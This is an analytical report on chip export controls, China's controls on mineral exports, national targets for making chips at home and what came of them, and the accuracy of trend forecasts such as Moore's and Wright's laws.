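The best study with a comparison group is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. It compares American firms whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls with similar suppliers whose customers did not. The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some whom the controls did not target, and didn't replace them with customers in the United States or allied countries. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell. This is good evidence that the controls reduced American suppliers' sales, but it doesn't show how much Chinese buyers lost, because they may have found other suppliers.

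Comparing Huawei's chips before and after the controls is about the best way available to judge their effect on China. In 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei launched the Ascend 910, which on paper did about twice as many 16-bit operations per second as Nvidia's best data-centre chip of the time. In 2026 Huawei's best chip does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The controls don't explain the whole reversal, because Nvidia has also had enormous revenue from the AI boom to spend on development. But the loss of TSMC and the lack of EUV account for a large part of it, because Huawei's designers were competitive when they could use the same factories as Nvidia.

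### China's minerals

China refines about 98% of the world's new gallium, roughly 60% of its germanium and about 90% of its rare earths, which are used in strong magnets. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the HBM rule, it banned sales of both to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

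American manufacturers felt the rare-earth controls within weeks. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for about a week in May because it lacked magnets. SemiAnalysis reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said resuming Nvidia's sales to China was necessary to restart mineral shipments. If that is right, China's leverage led the US to reverse a chip control in about three months.

In October 2025 China announced wider rules, which would have covered goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American rules cover chips made with American tools. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended the new rules for a year and its gallium and germanium ban until 27 November 2026. The United States suspended a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. China kept the licensing requirements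 it had introduced in April 2025, so it could still slow deliveries. After the remote-access rule of November 2026, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

China could close this chokepoint without having to persuade allies. But buyers can replace some of these materials more easily than a scanner. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and the world uses only a few hundred tonnes a year, so the main obstacle, as with neon, is that the market is too small to attract new suppliers. Governments can fix that with money. Replacing magnets takes longer because it requires mines, refineries and specialised factories. The US Defense Department bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials in July 2025, and each new magnet factory outside China will weaken China's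 position.

### Do the controls work, or do they speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can point to the size of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia and to its causes. Huawei is short of HBM and stuck on older nodes because of what the controls withhold. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues on this basis in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and the controls should stay. Huawei's own purchases support him. It bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024, and the researcher Lennart Heim asks in The Wire China why it would do that if it could make enough chips at home.

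A common objection is that China doesn't need to match Nvidia's output to train strong models or supply its armed forces, and that its models are only months behind. This is a fair objection to the claim that controls have kept China out of advanced AI, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that China has less compute than it would otherwise have, particularly for running models at scale.

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could never have won in open competition. SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, ran its fabs at 93.7% of capacity and raised its prices (James (2026), *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). By the third quarter, 90.8% of its revenue came from China. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay behind until at least 2030, but takes the critics' argument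 seriously when it comes to software. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software, and as Huawei fixes them, the chips become more attractive to other developers. Nvidia built its lead in much the same way.

But a captive market doesn't show that Chinese companies are catching up, only that they can sell what they make. SMIC's customers are already waiting for capacity that it can't easily add without better tools. Beijing has also created some of the captive market itself by keeping out H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, which limits Huawei's chances to improve its software through use.

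Both effects are probably real. The loss of foreign memory and machines reduces China's output now, while better software and domestic tools would take most of a decade to make up for it. Huawei's production in 2027 will be a useful test because that will be its first full year without the HBM stockpile. If output falls or stalls, the supporters' account of the last two years will look right. If Huawei again nearly doubles its shipments using mostly Chinese memory, substitution is moving considerably faster than Epoch AI forecast.

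## Have countries met their targets for making their own chips?

China and the European Union fell far short of their 2020 targets for making their own chips, and the European Commission forecasts that Europe will also miss its 2030 target. The size of China's shortfall depends on which chips count as Chinese. China announced self-sufficiency targets in 2015, with percentages and deadlines, and the United States and Japan have also set targets for making chips at home.

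### What counts as a home-made chip

The usual measure is the self-sufficiency rate:

self-sufficiency rate = value of chips produced in a country ÷ value of chips consumed there

According to the market research firm IC Insights' *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026* (2022), China's chip market was worth $186.5 billion in 2021, and fabs in China produced $31.2 billion of chips, or 16.7% of the market. But TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and other foreign companies owned many of those fabs. Companies headquartered in China produced only $12.3 billion, or 6.6% of the market.

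The higher figure is more useful to a government that mainly wants factories and jobs, and the lower one to a government worried about foreign pressure. A foreign owner can stop upgrading its fab, or the owner's government can forbid the upgrade.

Both figures probably understate Chinese output, because they mix the prices foundries charge for making chips with the higher prices at which chips are sold. Foundries such as SMIC, which make chips for the companies that design and sell them, accounted for $9.6 billion of the $12.3 billion. If designers charged twice what they paid the foundry (a ratio chosen only for illustration), the Chinese companies' output would be worth $21.9 billion, or about 12% of the market.

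The size of the market is just as uncertain. Factories in China put many of the chips they buy into phones and computers for export. The Chinese government's figures put China's share of the world chip market at 53.7% in 2016. Kim and VerWey, two staff members of the US International Trade Commission, estimated in *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap* (2019) that this share would be only about 20% without the chips that left the country inside finished goods.

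Published figures for 2016 can be combined to put China's chip self-sufficiency at anywhere from 7% to 97%. The low rate divides IC Insights' estimate of output in China, $13 billion, by PwC's estimate of the Chinese market, $180 billion. The high rate divides the Chinese government's output figure, $65.3 billion, by one-fifth of the world market, or about $67 billion. Nobody believes China was nearly self-sufficient in 2016, but each of these figures comes from a serious source.

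The official output figure is five times the IC Insights figure, probably because it covers more kinds of business. Kim and VerWey think it came from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which adds together the sales of chip designers, fabs and packaging plants, so its totals can count the same chip three times.

Recent estimates differ for similar reasons. Chinese companies provided 33% of the country's chip supply in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) forecast that fabs in China would produce $33.6 billion of chips in 2025, only 18% of the country's $183.0 billion market, even though that output includes foreign-owned fabs.

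Chinese companies' fabs in China can't have a larger share than all the fabs in China put together, so the two estimates must measure different things. The 33% probably includes chips that Chinese companies design and sell but have made abroad, for example by TSMC. A rate that includes them is a reasonable guide to how well Chinese chip companies are doing, but not to how much China could still produce if foreign foundries stopped taking its orders.

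Rates also vary widely by type of chip. The Asia Group's *China's Industrial Evolution* (2025), a consultancy memo, gives less than 1% for computing and control chips and 8% for power and memory chips. These figures may cover only chips for cars, since the memo gives them alongside a 95% dependence on foreign car chips.

### The targets and their results

The best-known Chinese target, 70% self-sufficiency by 2025, was for basic components and materials rather than chips specifically. It comes from *Made in China 2025* (2015), an industrial plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in May of that year. According to USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, the plan called for 40% self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70% by 2025 in basic components and materials, such as those used in aerospace, communications, railways and home appliances. IC Insights and much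 of the press have treated these as chip goals ever since.

The chip goals were in a separate document, the *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, which a state advisory committee issued in September 2015. The committee expected chip output in China to meet 49% of demand by 2020 and 75% by 2030, and in 2017 it raised these figures to 58% and 80%. The Chinese government describes the roadmap as non-binding, but a vice-premier endorsed it and most analysts treat it as semi-official, according to *Made in China 2025* (2025), a scorecard from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

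| Target | Set | Goal | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | 2015 | 40% | Home-made share of basic components and materials | about 16% for chips alone | USITO, IC Insights |
| China, 2025 | 2015 | 70% | Same | about 18% for chips alone | USITO, TechInsights |
| China, 2020 | 2015 | 49%, raised to 58% | Output in China as a share of its chip market | 16.6% | US-China commission, Kim and VerWey |
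| China, 2030 | 2015 | 75%, raised to 80% | Same | due 2030 | Kim and VerWey |
| China, 2020 | 2015 | 50% | Chinese share of its market for chipmaking tools | 16% in late 2024 | US-China commission |
| European Union, 2020 | 2013 | 20% | Share of world chip production | 9.8% in 2022 | European Commission |
| European Union, 2030 | 2021 | at least 20% | Share of world production by value | forecast of 11.7% | Council of the EU, EUbusiness |
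| United States, 2030 | 2024 | about 20% | Share of leading-edge logic chips made in the country | due 2030 | US Commerce Department |
| Japan, 2030 | 2023 | over 15 trillion yen | Chip sales of companies that make chips in Japan | due 2030 | Japanese trade ministry |
| Chinese industry executives, 2030 | 2026 | 80% | Self-sufficiency, apparently Chinese companies' share of supply | 33% in 2024 | TrendForce |

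China's 2020 result looks worse than it should, because the goal and the result come from different counts. The committee believed that China already met 41% of its own demand in 2015, so its goal required a rise of only eight points. IC Insights put the rate at 15.1% in 2014. The committee's own figures also changed. Its 2017 revision gave 33% for 2016, although output had supposedly risen from $48.3 billion to $65.3 billion in a year. Between the two editions, it raised its estimate of China's 2015 chip market from $118 billion to $166 billion. On the committee's own count, China would still have fallen short in 2020, though probably by less.

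The roadmap also set a goal for wafer capacity, 700,000 300-millimetre wafers a month by 2020, and China may have come closer to meeting that one. Based on figures in eeNews Europe's *IC Insights, SEMI far apart on significance of Chinese IC production*, three foreign-owned fabs in China, belonging to SK Hynix, Samsung and Intel, already had a combined capacity of 370,000 a month in December 2018. A wafer of cheap chips counts as much as a wafer of AI processors, so a country that builds many older fabs does much better on a target measured in wafers than on one measured in dollars.

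In 2013 the European Commission proposed doubling Europe's share of world chip production to about 20% by 2020. Europe missed that target, and the Commission set the 20% goal again for 2030. The Council of the EU quotes the new goal as 20% of world production by value "for the production of cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors", which could mean a fifth of all chips or a fifth of the advanced ones.

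The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) took the 20% target to cover all chips and called it highly unlikely to be met. In July 2024 the Commission forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, according to EUbusiness. Annemie Turtelboom, who led the audit, said that Europe would need roughly four times its present capacity to reach 20%, as van Gerven reported in *EU Chips Act "needs a reality check," say auditors* (2025). Reaching 20% means roughly doubling Europe's share, so her estimate implies that world output will also double. On that assumption, Europe would have to more than double its output even to reach 11.7%.

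The American goal comes from Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who said in February 2024 that the country was on track to make about a fifth of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030. It made almost none in 2022. TSMC's Arizona fabs count towards this goal even though the company is Taiwanese. American firms had about half of the world's chip revenue in 2016, while the United States had about 13% of manufacturing capacity, so the country had little need for a target based on ownership.

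Japan's trade ministry set a target of more than 15 trillion yen in chip sales, about three times the 2020 level. A weaker yen or higher memory prices would bring Japan closer to that target without any new fabs, and Japan could also reach it while losing market share.

### The 2026 plan

The latest Chinese goal comes from industry. In March 2026, TrendForce reported that 13 executives of leading chip companies had proposed a roadmap for the government's 2026–2030 five-year plan. They want China to reach 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, to build and test 7 nm production lines that use only Chinese equipment, and to achieve stable production at 14 nm. SMIC already makes 7 nm-class chips on foreign scanners, so the 14 nm goal probably also refers to lines that rely mainly on Chinese tools.

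TechInsights expects China's chip market to grow by 8% a year to about $270 billion in 2030. By its count, making 80% of that domestically would mean producing about $215 billion of chips, more than six times the 2025 output. Output would have to grow by about 45% a year, compared with about 5% a year from 2018 to 2025. On Nikkei's count, which starts from 33%, the required growth is about 25% a year, which is still very fast but at least conceivable.

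The 7 nm line is a narrower goal, and a test line could meet it without producing many chips. But a line built only from Chinese tools needs a Chinese machine for every step, so it can't be finished until all of them are ready. Chinese toolmakers met only 9.6% of domestic demand for equipment at 14 to 20 nm in 2023, according to the US-China commission. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* reports that Naura, AMEC and ACM Research make world-class tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and plating. They can't yet cover lithography or advanced inspection. The 7 nm line would need a Chinese immersion scanner, but SMEE has never confirmed that it can mass-produce one, and it's unclear whether a 28 nm-class machine from another Shanghai company, which SMIC was reportedly testing, is ready for production.

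### Forecasts by people without a target to defend

IC Insights was more accurate than the Chinese planners, though it too was consistently optimistic.

| Published | Year forecast | Forecast share | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2020 | 17% | 15.9% |
| 2017 | 2025 | 25% | about 18% |
| January 2021 | 2025 | 19.4% | about 18% |
| May 2022 | 2026 | 21.2% | not yet known |

The 2017 figures appear in Electronic Specifier's *China’s MIC 2025 results for ICs predicted to fall short*. In 2019 and 2020 IC Insights forecast 20.5% for 2023 and 20.7% for 2024, which were probably too high as well. It tended to expect a gain of about one percentage point a year, but the actual gain between 2014 and 2025 was about 0.3 points a year.

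The 2017 forecasts are hard to score exactly because IC Insights later changed its historical figures. It put China's 2011 rate at 9.8% in 2017, but at 12.7% in 2022. Part of the apparent rise since 2017 therefore comes from the change in counting, and the 2017 forecasts were probably further off than they look.

The good forecast in the third row was also partly luck. IC Insights' *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its “Made in China 2025” Goals for ICs* (2021) forecast output in China of $43.2 billion in 2025 and a rate of 19.4%, which implies a market of about $223 billion. TechInsights' figures for that year are $33.6 billion and $183 billion. IC Insights was too high by 29% on output and 22% on the market, and these errors nearly cancelled because the rate is output divided by market size.

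In 2018 the trade association SEMI forecast that China would have 20% of world chip manufacturing by 2020. If SEMI meant share by value, this forecast was much further off, because China's fabs had 5.7% that year. But SEMI tracks fab construction, so it may have meant wafer capacity, which would have made the forecast far more reasonable. eeNews Europe noted at the time that SEMI had given little background.

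Forecasters in the late 1980s expected the American chip industry to lose to Japan, whose firms dominated DRAM. In 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, warned that leadership in chip technology would soon move overseas and that the American military would come to depend on foreign suppliers. But Japanese firms lost their lead in DRAM in the 1990s, and American firms kept their lead in chip design.

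The task force was still partly right, because American companies now depend on a foreign manufacturer, based in Taiwan, for most advanced chips. Asian companies outside Japan grew from 4% of the world chip market in 1990 to 34% by 2021, according to figures in Design & Reuse. Anyone extending the trends of the 1980s would have had little reason to predict that growth.

In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States would have 28% of world capacity for logic chips below 10 nm by 2032, up from none in 2022. The association lobbies for American subsidies, so it had an interest in a high figure. The forecast also includes 7 nm chips, which will have been in volume production for 14 years by 2032, so the United States could reach 28% and still make few of the newest chips.

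### Why countries fell short

Some of the targets were unrealistic from the start. Kim and VerWey calculated that meeting China's revised goals would mean Chinese fabs making most of the world's chips by 2027 and 57% of them by 2030, while the value of American output shrank from $40.7 billion to $34.9 billion. China's planners assumed that the leading foreign companies would lose market share without responding. They also assumed that China's share of world chip purchases would rise from 53% to 70%, even though rising wages were already pushing electronics assembly towards South-East Asia.

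The Commission expects European capacity to grow significantly but Europe's global share to barely rise, because the rest of the world is building too. The Commission also controls little of the money, and the auditors point out that meeting the target depends mainly on national governments and private companies. Funding is concentrated in a few large projects, so one cancellation can affect the whole sector. In 2025 Intel abandoned the largest of these, a planned €30 billion fab complex in Magdeburg.

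China had plenty of money but lacked technology. In 2017 IC Insights counted about $20 billion of approved national funding and almost $100 billion more that might come from local governments and private investors, enough for at least ten large fabs. But the technology planned for every new Chinese-owned fab was at least two generations behind the leaders'. China first tried to buy the technology it needed. The state-backed Tsinghua Unigroup offered about $23 billion for Micron, which refused, largely because it expected the US government to block the sale. Fujian Jinhua, a new DRAM company, started building a $5.65 billion fab in 2016 with technology from Taiwan's UMC. UMC had recruited engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiaries and told them to bring Micron's process details, and a long legal battle followed.

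Publishing the targets probably made it harder for China to get the technology. Foreign governments saw them as a plan to displace their companies and began to block Chinese acquisitions. In 2018 the US Trade Representative made 116 references to *Made in China 2025* in a report accusing China of acquiring foreign technology unfairly, according to The Asia Group. The US then imposed tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, and its export controls later slowed Chinese chipmaking further. China began dropping the slogan from official documents in 2018 but kept the policy.

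### What China gained anyway

China has gained most in older chips. Chinese companies had 33% of world capacity for logic chips at 28 nm and above in 2023, up from 19% in 2015, according to the US-China commission. Over that period, China's capacity for these chips grew more than four times as fast as world demand. Lily Feng, president of SEMI China, expects the country's share of world capacity for older chips to reach 42% by 2028, up from 25% in 2024. Her 2024 figure is lower than the commission's for 2023, so the two figures evidently cover different sets of chips.

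China's SMIC passed GlobalFoundries in early 2024 to become the third-largest foundry, and Taiwan's Powerchip is moving into AI-related products because it can't match Chinese prices. Some analysts expect China to be self-sufficient in older chips by 2030.

The gains in memory are more surprising. In 2017 IC Insights thought them close to impossible, arguing that a newcomer could hardly make DRAM or flash memory (which keeps data when the power is off) without infringing the established firms' patents. Yet the Chinese firm CXMT is now the fourth-largest DRAM maker, and Tom's Hardware calls flash memory from YMTC, another Chinese firm, world-class. Chinese fabs also gave the country's toolmakers a first market.

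China's state-led investment in its chip industry had exceeded $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the United States set aside for chips in its CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Private and foreign companies have invested tens of billions more.

### Does missing a target mean that the policy failed?

A government can miss a target because its policy did nothing or because the target was unrealistic. Turtelboom said that Europe's 20% target was "essentially aspirational", and the roadmap's numbers for China were no more realistic. Judging a policy requires knowing how much a country would have produced without it. There is little evidence of that, because no country resembling China or the European Union went without a chip policy. For Europe, a forecast gain of two percentage points in eight years suggests that the policy's effect is not large, unless Europe's share would otherwise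 have fallen.

Critics of China's policy can point to its costs instead. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that local governments wasted a great deal of money on duplicate projects, that productivity growth across the economy stagnated over the decade, and that some industries, including the one making older chips, had too much capacity. Chinese chipmakers that sell below cost can take market share without repaying the investment.

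Andreas Mischer of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, thinks Beijing would accept this. In *Made in China 2025*, he argues that the policy began as a way to make China richer and became an effort to control its own supply chains after Washington restricted ZTE and Huawei. On that view, a loss-making chip industry could be worth having as insurance. But this argument could excuse almost any amount of spending.

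Protection against a cut-off has to cover every necessary part, and a national average doesn't measure that. IC Insights recalled in 2017 that the US government tried in the early 1980s to ensure that every material and machine used in its military chips had at least one American supplier, but gave up because there were thousands of items. Chips are far more complicated now. China could reach 80% by value and still be unable to make a competitive AI chip if the remaining fifth included advanced processors and HBM. Its largest gains so far have been in older chips, for which it already had several foreign suppliers, so the rise in its market share overstates how much foreign leverage has fallen.

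## How well have trend lines predicted chip progress?

Forecasts of technical progress in chips have been more accurate than forecasts of national chip output, which have mostly failed. Gordon Moore's first prediction was within a factor of two after ten years, and chipmakers kept adding components at close to his revised rate for decades. Engineers who predicted that progress would soon stop were usually wrong. But chipmakers helped the trend come true by planning their work around it, and people redefined it when it no longer fit.

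### Moore's two forecasts

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, extended a line through only five points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip of about 60 components that his company, Fairchild, had not yet released. He assumed ten more years of annual doubling and forecast 65,000 components per chip for 1975. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that he hadn't expected much precision and mainly wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits had a future.

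The most complex chip on Moore's chart for 1975 was a 16-kilobit memory built as a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores bits as packets of charge in tightly packed cells. Moore counted it as 32,000 components, half of what he had forecast. The number of components had therefore doubled nine times in ten years, one fewer than he expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* also reports nine doublings. This is growth of about 87% a year, compared with the 100% he had expected.

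Moore's forecast does worse on a stricter test. He forecast the number of components per chip at which each component would cost least, but his 1975 chart showed the most complex chips on sale. He expected the two numbers to be close. CCD memories also never caught on. *Establishing Moore's Law*, a history by the business scholar Mollick (2006), dates the first 16-kilobit DRAMs to 1976, so the largest DRAM of 1975 held four kilobits. At two components per bit, which is how Moore counted the CCD, that is about 8,000 components, an eighth of the forecast. Mollick also found that Moore left 1965 to 1968 off his chart because no product then came close to the technical limit. The chart therefore looks smoother than the history of the chips people could buy.

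In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore attributed the growth in components per chip since 1959 to a factor of 20 from larger chips, a factor of 32 from finer lines, and a factor of about 100 from designs that wasted less space. CCDs had almost no wasted space left, so he expected better designs to add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have produced 640-fold growth (20 × 32) over those 16 years. That is a doubling about every 21 months, close to the two years he forecast.

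Moore was right about the new rate but wrong about when it would start. Intel was preparing larger CCD memories, so he allowed for about five more years of annual doubling. Engineers then discovered that alpha particles from a chip's packaging could wipe out stored bits. CCDs were especially vulnerable, Intel never sold the larger ones, and the slowdown began at once. Five more annual doublings would have meant about a million components per chip in 1980. Hitachi's 64-kilobit DRAM, introduced that year, had about 130,000 on the same count, so Moore's forecast was about eight times too high after five years.

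Over longer periods the two-year rate held up well. Chips went from 32,000 components in 1975 to 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 in 2022, about 21 doublings in 47 years, or one every 26 or 27 months. But small errors in a growth rate compound, so a forecast from the 1975 chip that assumed a doubling exactly every two years would have given about 380 billion transistors for 2022, nearly five times too many.

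Mollick argues that Moore's law is really several laws, each of which replaced the last when conditions changed. Moore published his 1975 revision before the data showed a slowdown, so it counts as a forecast. But he described the new rate only loosely, and people then treated whatever rate the industry achieved as the law. Mollick found that the number of transistors per square millimetre of DRAM doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, a 2015 IEEE Spectrum essay by the lithography specialist Chris Mack, says the number of transistors on a memory chip doubled about every 18 months. Both figures can be right, because memory chips also grew larger, which raised the number of transistors per chip faster than the number per square millimetre.

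### Has progress slowed since 2010?

A 47-year average can hide a recent slowdown. For example, Intel took about five years instead of two to move from 14 nm to 10 nm. According to the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*, processor architects report a general slowdown since about 2010, and experts disagree about when the law will stop applying. Part of the disagreement is about what to count.

The number of transistors per chip has kept rising, but larger dies, one of Moore's two remaining sources of growth, have nearly reached their limit. Nvidia's H100 is already close to the largest area that a scanner can print in one exposure. The next generation, Blackwell, joins two dies in one package, with 208 billion transistors in total. The number of transistors per chip rose 2.6 times in two years, faster than Moore's law, if the package counts as one chip, but only 1.3 times if each die counts separately.

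Cost per transistor is a third measure of chip progress, and its decline slowed even while transistors kept shrinking at the usual pace. For decades chipmakers kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon about constant, so cost per transistor fell as fast as transistor area. Mack estimated in 2015 that over the previous decade the area of a transistor had shrunk by about 25% a year, while the cost per unit of area had risen by about 10% a year. Cost per transistor therefore fell by about 17% a year (0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825) instead of 25%, and halved every 3.6 years rather than every 2.4.

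Mack suspected that cost per transistor might stop falling in 2015. Chipmakers don't publish what a wafer costs them to make, so outsiders have to rely on estimates to judge whether he was right. Cost per transistor matters at least as much as transistor count for forecasts of computing power, since a buyer with a fixed budget gains little from denser chips if each transistor costs the same as before.

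### How a shared timetable helped the trend

A chipmaker can't move to a new node until its suppliers have machines and materials that all work at the new dimensions, which take years to develop. If a toolmaker finishes early, it has no customers yet, and if it finishes late, it can hold up everyone else. These companies can avoid much of the problem by agreeing on a date.

The American industry began publishing such dates in a national roadmap in 1992. Trade associations from Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan joined for the 1999 edition, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The five regions made about 95% of the world's chips, according to the Japanese association now called JEITA. The roadmap set out the industry's research needs for the next 15 years (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, extracts from the 2001 edition). For example, a supplier of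 resist could look up how fine a line its product would have to print and by what year.

The timetable rested on simple arithmetic. Each new node reduces the spacing between lines to about 0.7 of what it was. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, a transistor then takes up half the area and twice as many fit on the chip. If a new node arrives every T years, the spacing shrinks each year by

1 − 0.5^(1/(2T))

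Planners assumed in the 1994 roadmap that chip density would double every three years, but the industry doubled it every two, according to the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003). Feature sizes shrink by 10.9% a year on a three-year cycle and 15.9% on a two-year cycle. Over nine years, chips become eight times as dense on the three-year cycle and about 23 times as dense on the two-year cycle.

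The 2001 edition was also too cautious. The table compares its dates, as Semiconductor Digest reported them, with the approximate years in the earlier list of nodes.

| Node | Date in the 2001 ITRS | Approximate actual date | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2003 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 2007 | 2005 | 2 |
| 45 nm | 2010 | 2007 | 3 |
| 32 nm | 2013 | 2009–2010 | 3 to 4 |

Part of the gap comes from how nodes were named. The ITRS based its nodes on the spacing of lines in memory chips, while makers of logic chips increasingly used node names as labels rather than as measurements. The actual dimensions of a chip sold as 45 nm in 2007 were probably less than three years ahead of the roadmap.

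The roadmap can't have created the trend, which was already about 30 years old in 1992. Mollick gives more weight to competition, and his main example is the 64-kilobit DRAM. Most American firms tried to use techniques meant for the following generation and ran into delays, while Japanese firms improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. He argues that in previous generations, delays at a few American companies would have postponed the new chip for everyone. Foreign competition kept firms close to the trend, because those that fell behind lost customers and those that tried to jump ahead risked arriving late.

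Competition also explains why the industry reached new nodes sooner than its own roadmap projected, because each company tried to beat the published dates. If the roadmap had set the pace, new nodes would have kept to the three-year cycle. The roadmap probably did more to help suppliers finish at the same time than to set the pace.

A trend that depends on planning and competition can weaken when the participants change. The final International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors came out in 2016, when only a handful of companies were still developing leading-edge logic. Extending the trend after that meant assuming those few companies would keep paying for development.

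### Forecasts that scaling would end

People declared optical lithography finished in 1977 and again in 1986, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). In 1995, Moore could see no way for conventional optics to go below 180 nm, though he remembered some engineers saying the same about 1,000 nm. Twenty years later, chipmakers were still printing their most advanced chips with immersion scanners that used 193 nm light, often with several exposures per layer.

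Others expected falling yields to stop progress. A widely used chart from around 2004 showed yields declining with each new node. Chipmakers were still getting good yields at 28 nm, five nodes after 180 nm. Those who extended the line downwards hadn't allowed for processing improvements that reduced defects in each layer, or for fabs adding layers more slowly than before.

The roadmap's own engineers gave the best-informed warnings, marking in red every requirement that nobody knew how to meet in production. The industry called these entries "red bricks". In the 1999 edition they warned that a wall of red bricks could block further scaling by 2005, and in 2001 they warned that chipmakers might reach it as early as 2003. One problem was that the insulating layer that controls each transistor was becoming so thin that current leaked through it.

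Chipmakers reached 90 nm in about 2003 and 65 nm in about 2005. Intel began selling chips with a new, thicker insulating material in 2007, after about a decade of industry work on such materials. Leakage was a real problem, but it did not stop transistors from shrinking, which the engineers had thought possible. It did help to end the rise in clock speeds, which the ITRS kept forecasting for several more years.

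The engineers published these warnings partly to prevent them from coming true, so the warnings shouldn't count as ordinary failed forecasts. Kahng (2002), who worked on the roadmap, also defined a red brick as something requiring billions of dollars of research. A red entry showed companies where to spend that money. Publishing target dates and barriers made it more likely that suppliers would meet the dates and that someone would find a way past the barriers.

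Moore thought in 1995 that money would be a bigger obstacle than physics. A typical piece of equipment had cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. He expected construction of the first $3 billion fab to start by 1998. He also argued that the industry's revenue growth had to slow, because if it continued on trend, chips would go from 0.1% of world output in 1986 to 1% in 2005, 10% in 2025 and all of it by mid-century. Growth did slow, and chip sales were still below 1% of world output in 2025.

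Moore expected rising costs to slow technical progress. They did drive out most companies, but the few that remained had enough customers between them to pay for further nodes.

Each failed forecast of the end of transistor shrinking was based on an obstacle that engineers later got past. That is a reason to distrust confident dates for the end, but shrinking will stop at some point, because a transistor with too few atoms won't work.

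### Trends in time and Wright's law

Chips are only one technology, and writers may remember Moore's law because it happened to work. Testing trend lines on many technologies is fairer. In a hindcast, researchers make a forecast using only the data available by some past year, then compare it with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies and six possible laws of progress. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, did well. Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, did slightly better. Under Wright's law, cost depends on how much the industry has produced in total:

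cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the rate given earlier for DRAM makers.

Wright's law and Moore's law make almost the same forecast as long as output grows exponentially. If cumulative output doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost with each doubling is also a fall of about 11% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's, and that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

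Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when output growth changes. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 20%, and output starts to double every four years instead of every two. Over eight years, extending the old trend in time would predict that cost falls to 41% of its starting level, while Wright's law would predict a fall to only 64%. Most of the historical data can't show which forecast is right, because few of the technologies it covers had a large, sudden change in output. The choice matters for chips because a boom or slump in investment would speed up or slow down progress under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

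### How large an error to expect

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ask how far off a trend forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year permanently raises the future path of cost. Someone who fits a straight line to the data usually assumes that cost returns to the line after a bad year, and so underestimates how far it can move away from the line.

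In its simple form, the typical error after t years is

error ≈ s × √(t + t²/m)

where s is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The error is in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.5 means that the forecast is off by a factor of about 1.6.

The t under the square root comes from new shocks during the forecast period, and the t²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by dividing the total change over the past m years by m, so past shocks leave an error of about s/√m in the yearly rate. Over t years, that error grows to s × t/√m, whose square is s² × t²/m.

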